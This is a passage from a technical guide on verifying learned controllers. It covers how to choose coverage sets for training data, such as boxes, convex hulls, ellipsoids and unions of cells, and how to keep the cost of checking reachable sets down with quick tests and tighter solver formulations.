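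2. If the data have a few large gaps, subtract them. This needs a linear-programming solver.
3. If the data are convex but the boxes are too loose, use the hull. Store its facets up to about six dimensions and the samples beyond that. With a semidefinite solver, an ellipsoid is an alternative for a rounded cloud.
4. If the data follow curved paths, use small overlapping boxes around the samples and split J. A polynomial of higher degree is an option for a smooth curved region in a few dimensions, again with a semidefinite solver.
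5. If the data are spread thinly over ten or more dimensions, changing the shape will not help much. Collect samples along the trajectories that the new controller will follow, or use known physics to remove inputs from the learned part.

Even when the data come from a convex region, their convex hull can miss most new pairs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows this for higher dimensions, but it can also happen in two. If a system nearly always circles at the same amplitude, almost every new pair lies just outside the polygon through the old ones.

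The number of checks matters as much as the time for each. If the analyst cuts the initial set into 512 pieces and follows them for 100 steps, the analysis needs 51,200 checks. Arithmetic tests finish these in seconds, but mixed-integer programs that take one second each would need about 14 hours.

Two quick tests can settle most cases before the analyst has to check J against the union itself. J is not covered if it extends beyond a box drawn around the whole union, and it is covered if it fits in a single cell or in any larger box known to be covered. Only the remaining sets, usually those near a boundary or a gap, need splitting or a solver. If the quick tests settle 95% of the checks, the time falls from 14 hours to 43 minutes.

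The outer box must enclose the cells, not just the samples. For the 561 small boxes, it is [−0.1, 3.1] in each coordinate. Passing this outer test does not prove coverage, since B passes it without being covered.

### Signs of a wrong choice

If the check accepts sets far from any sample, the coverage set is too loose. The engineer can detect this by recording the distance from the centre of each accepted set to the nearest sample. For B this distance is 0.4, four times the grid spacing. A few such cases in the same place suggest subtracting a gap from the coverage set, while many in different places suggest replacing the enclosing shape with a union.

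If alarms disappear when the analyst splits J, as with C, the cells are too small or overlap too little. Larger cells or more overlap will save time, though larger cells may also raise ε. If an alarm disappears only after the analyst splits the initial set and recomputes the later steps, the reachable set was too loose, and the coverage set may be adequate.

If the solver's time doubles with each added cell, 20 more cells will make the solver about a million times slower. The formulation is the first thing to check. *Mixed-Integer MPC-Based Motion Planning Using Hybrid Zonotopes with Tight Relaxations* (2024) notes that the common Big-M method, which switches constraints off by adding a large constant, has weak relaxations that slow the solver down. If a tighter formulation doesn't help, the engineer can merge neighbouring cells into larger boxes, subtract gaps from an enclosing set or, in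 low dimensions, use Chan's algorithm.
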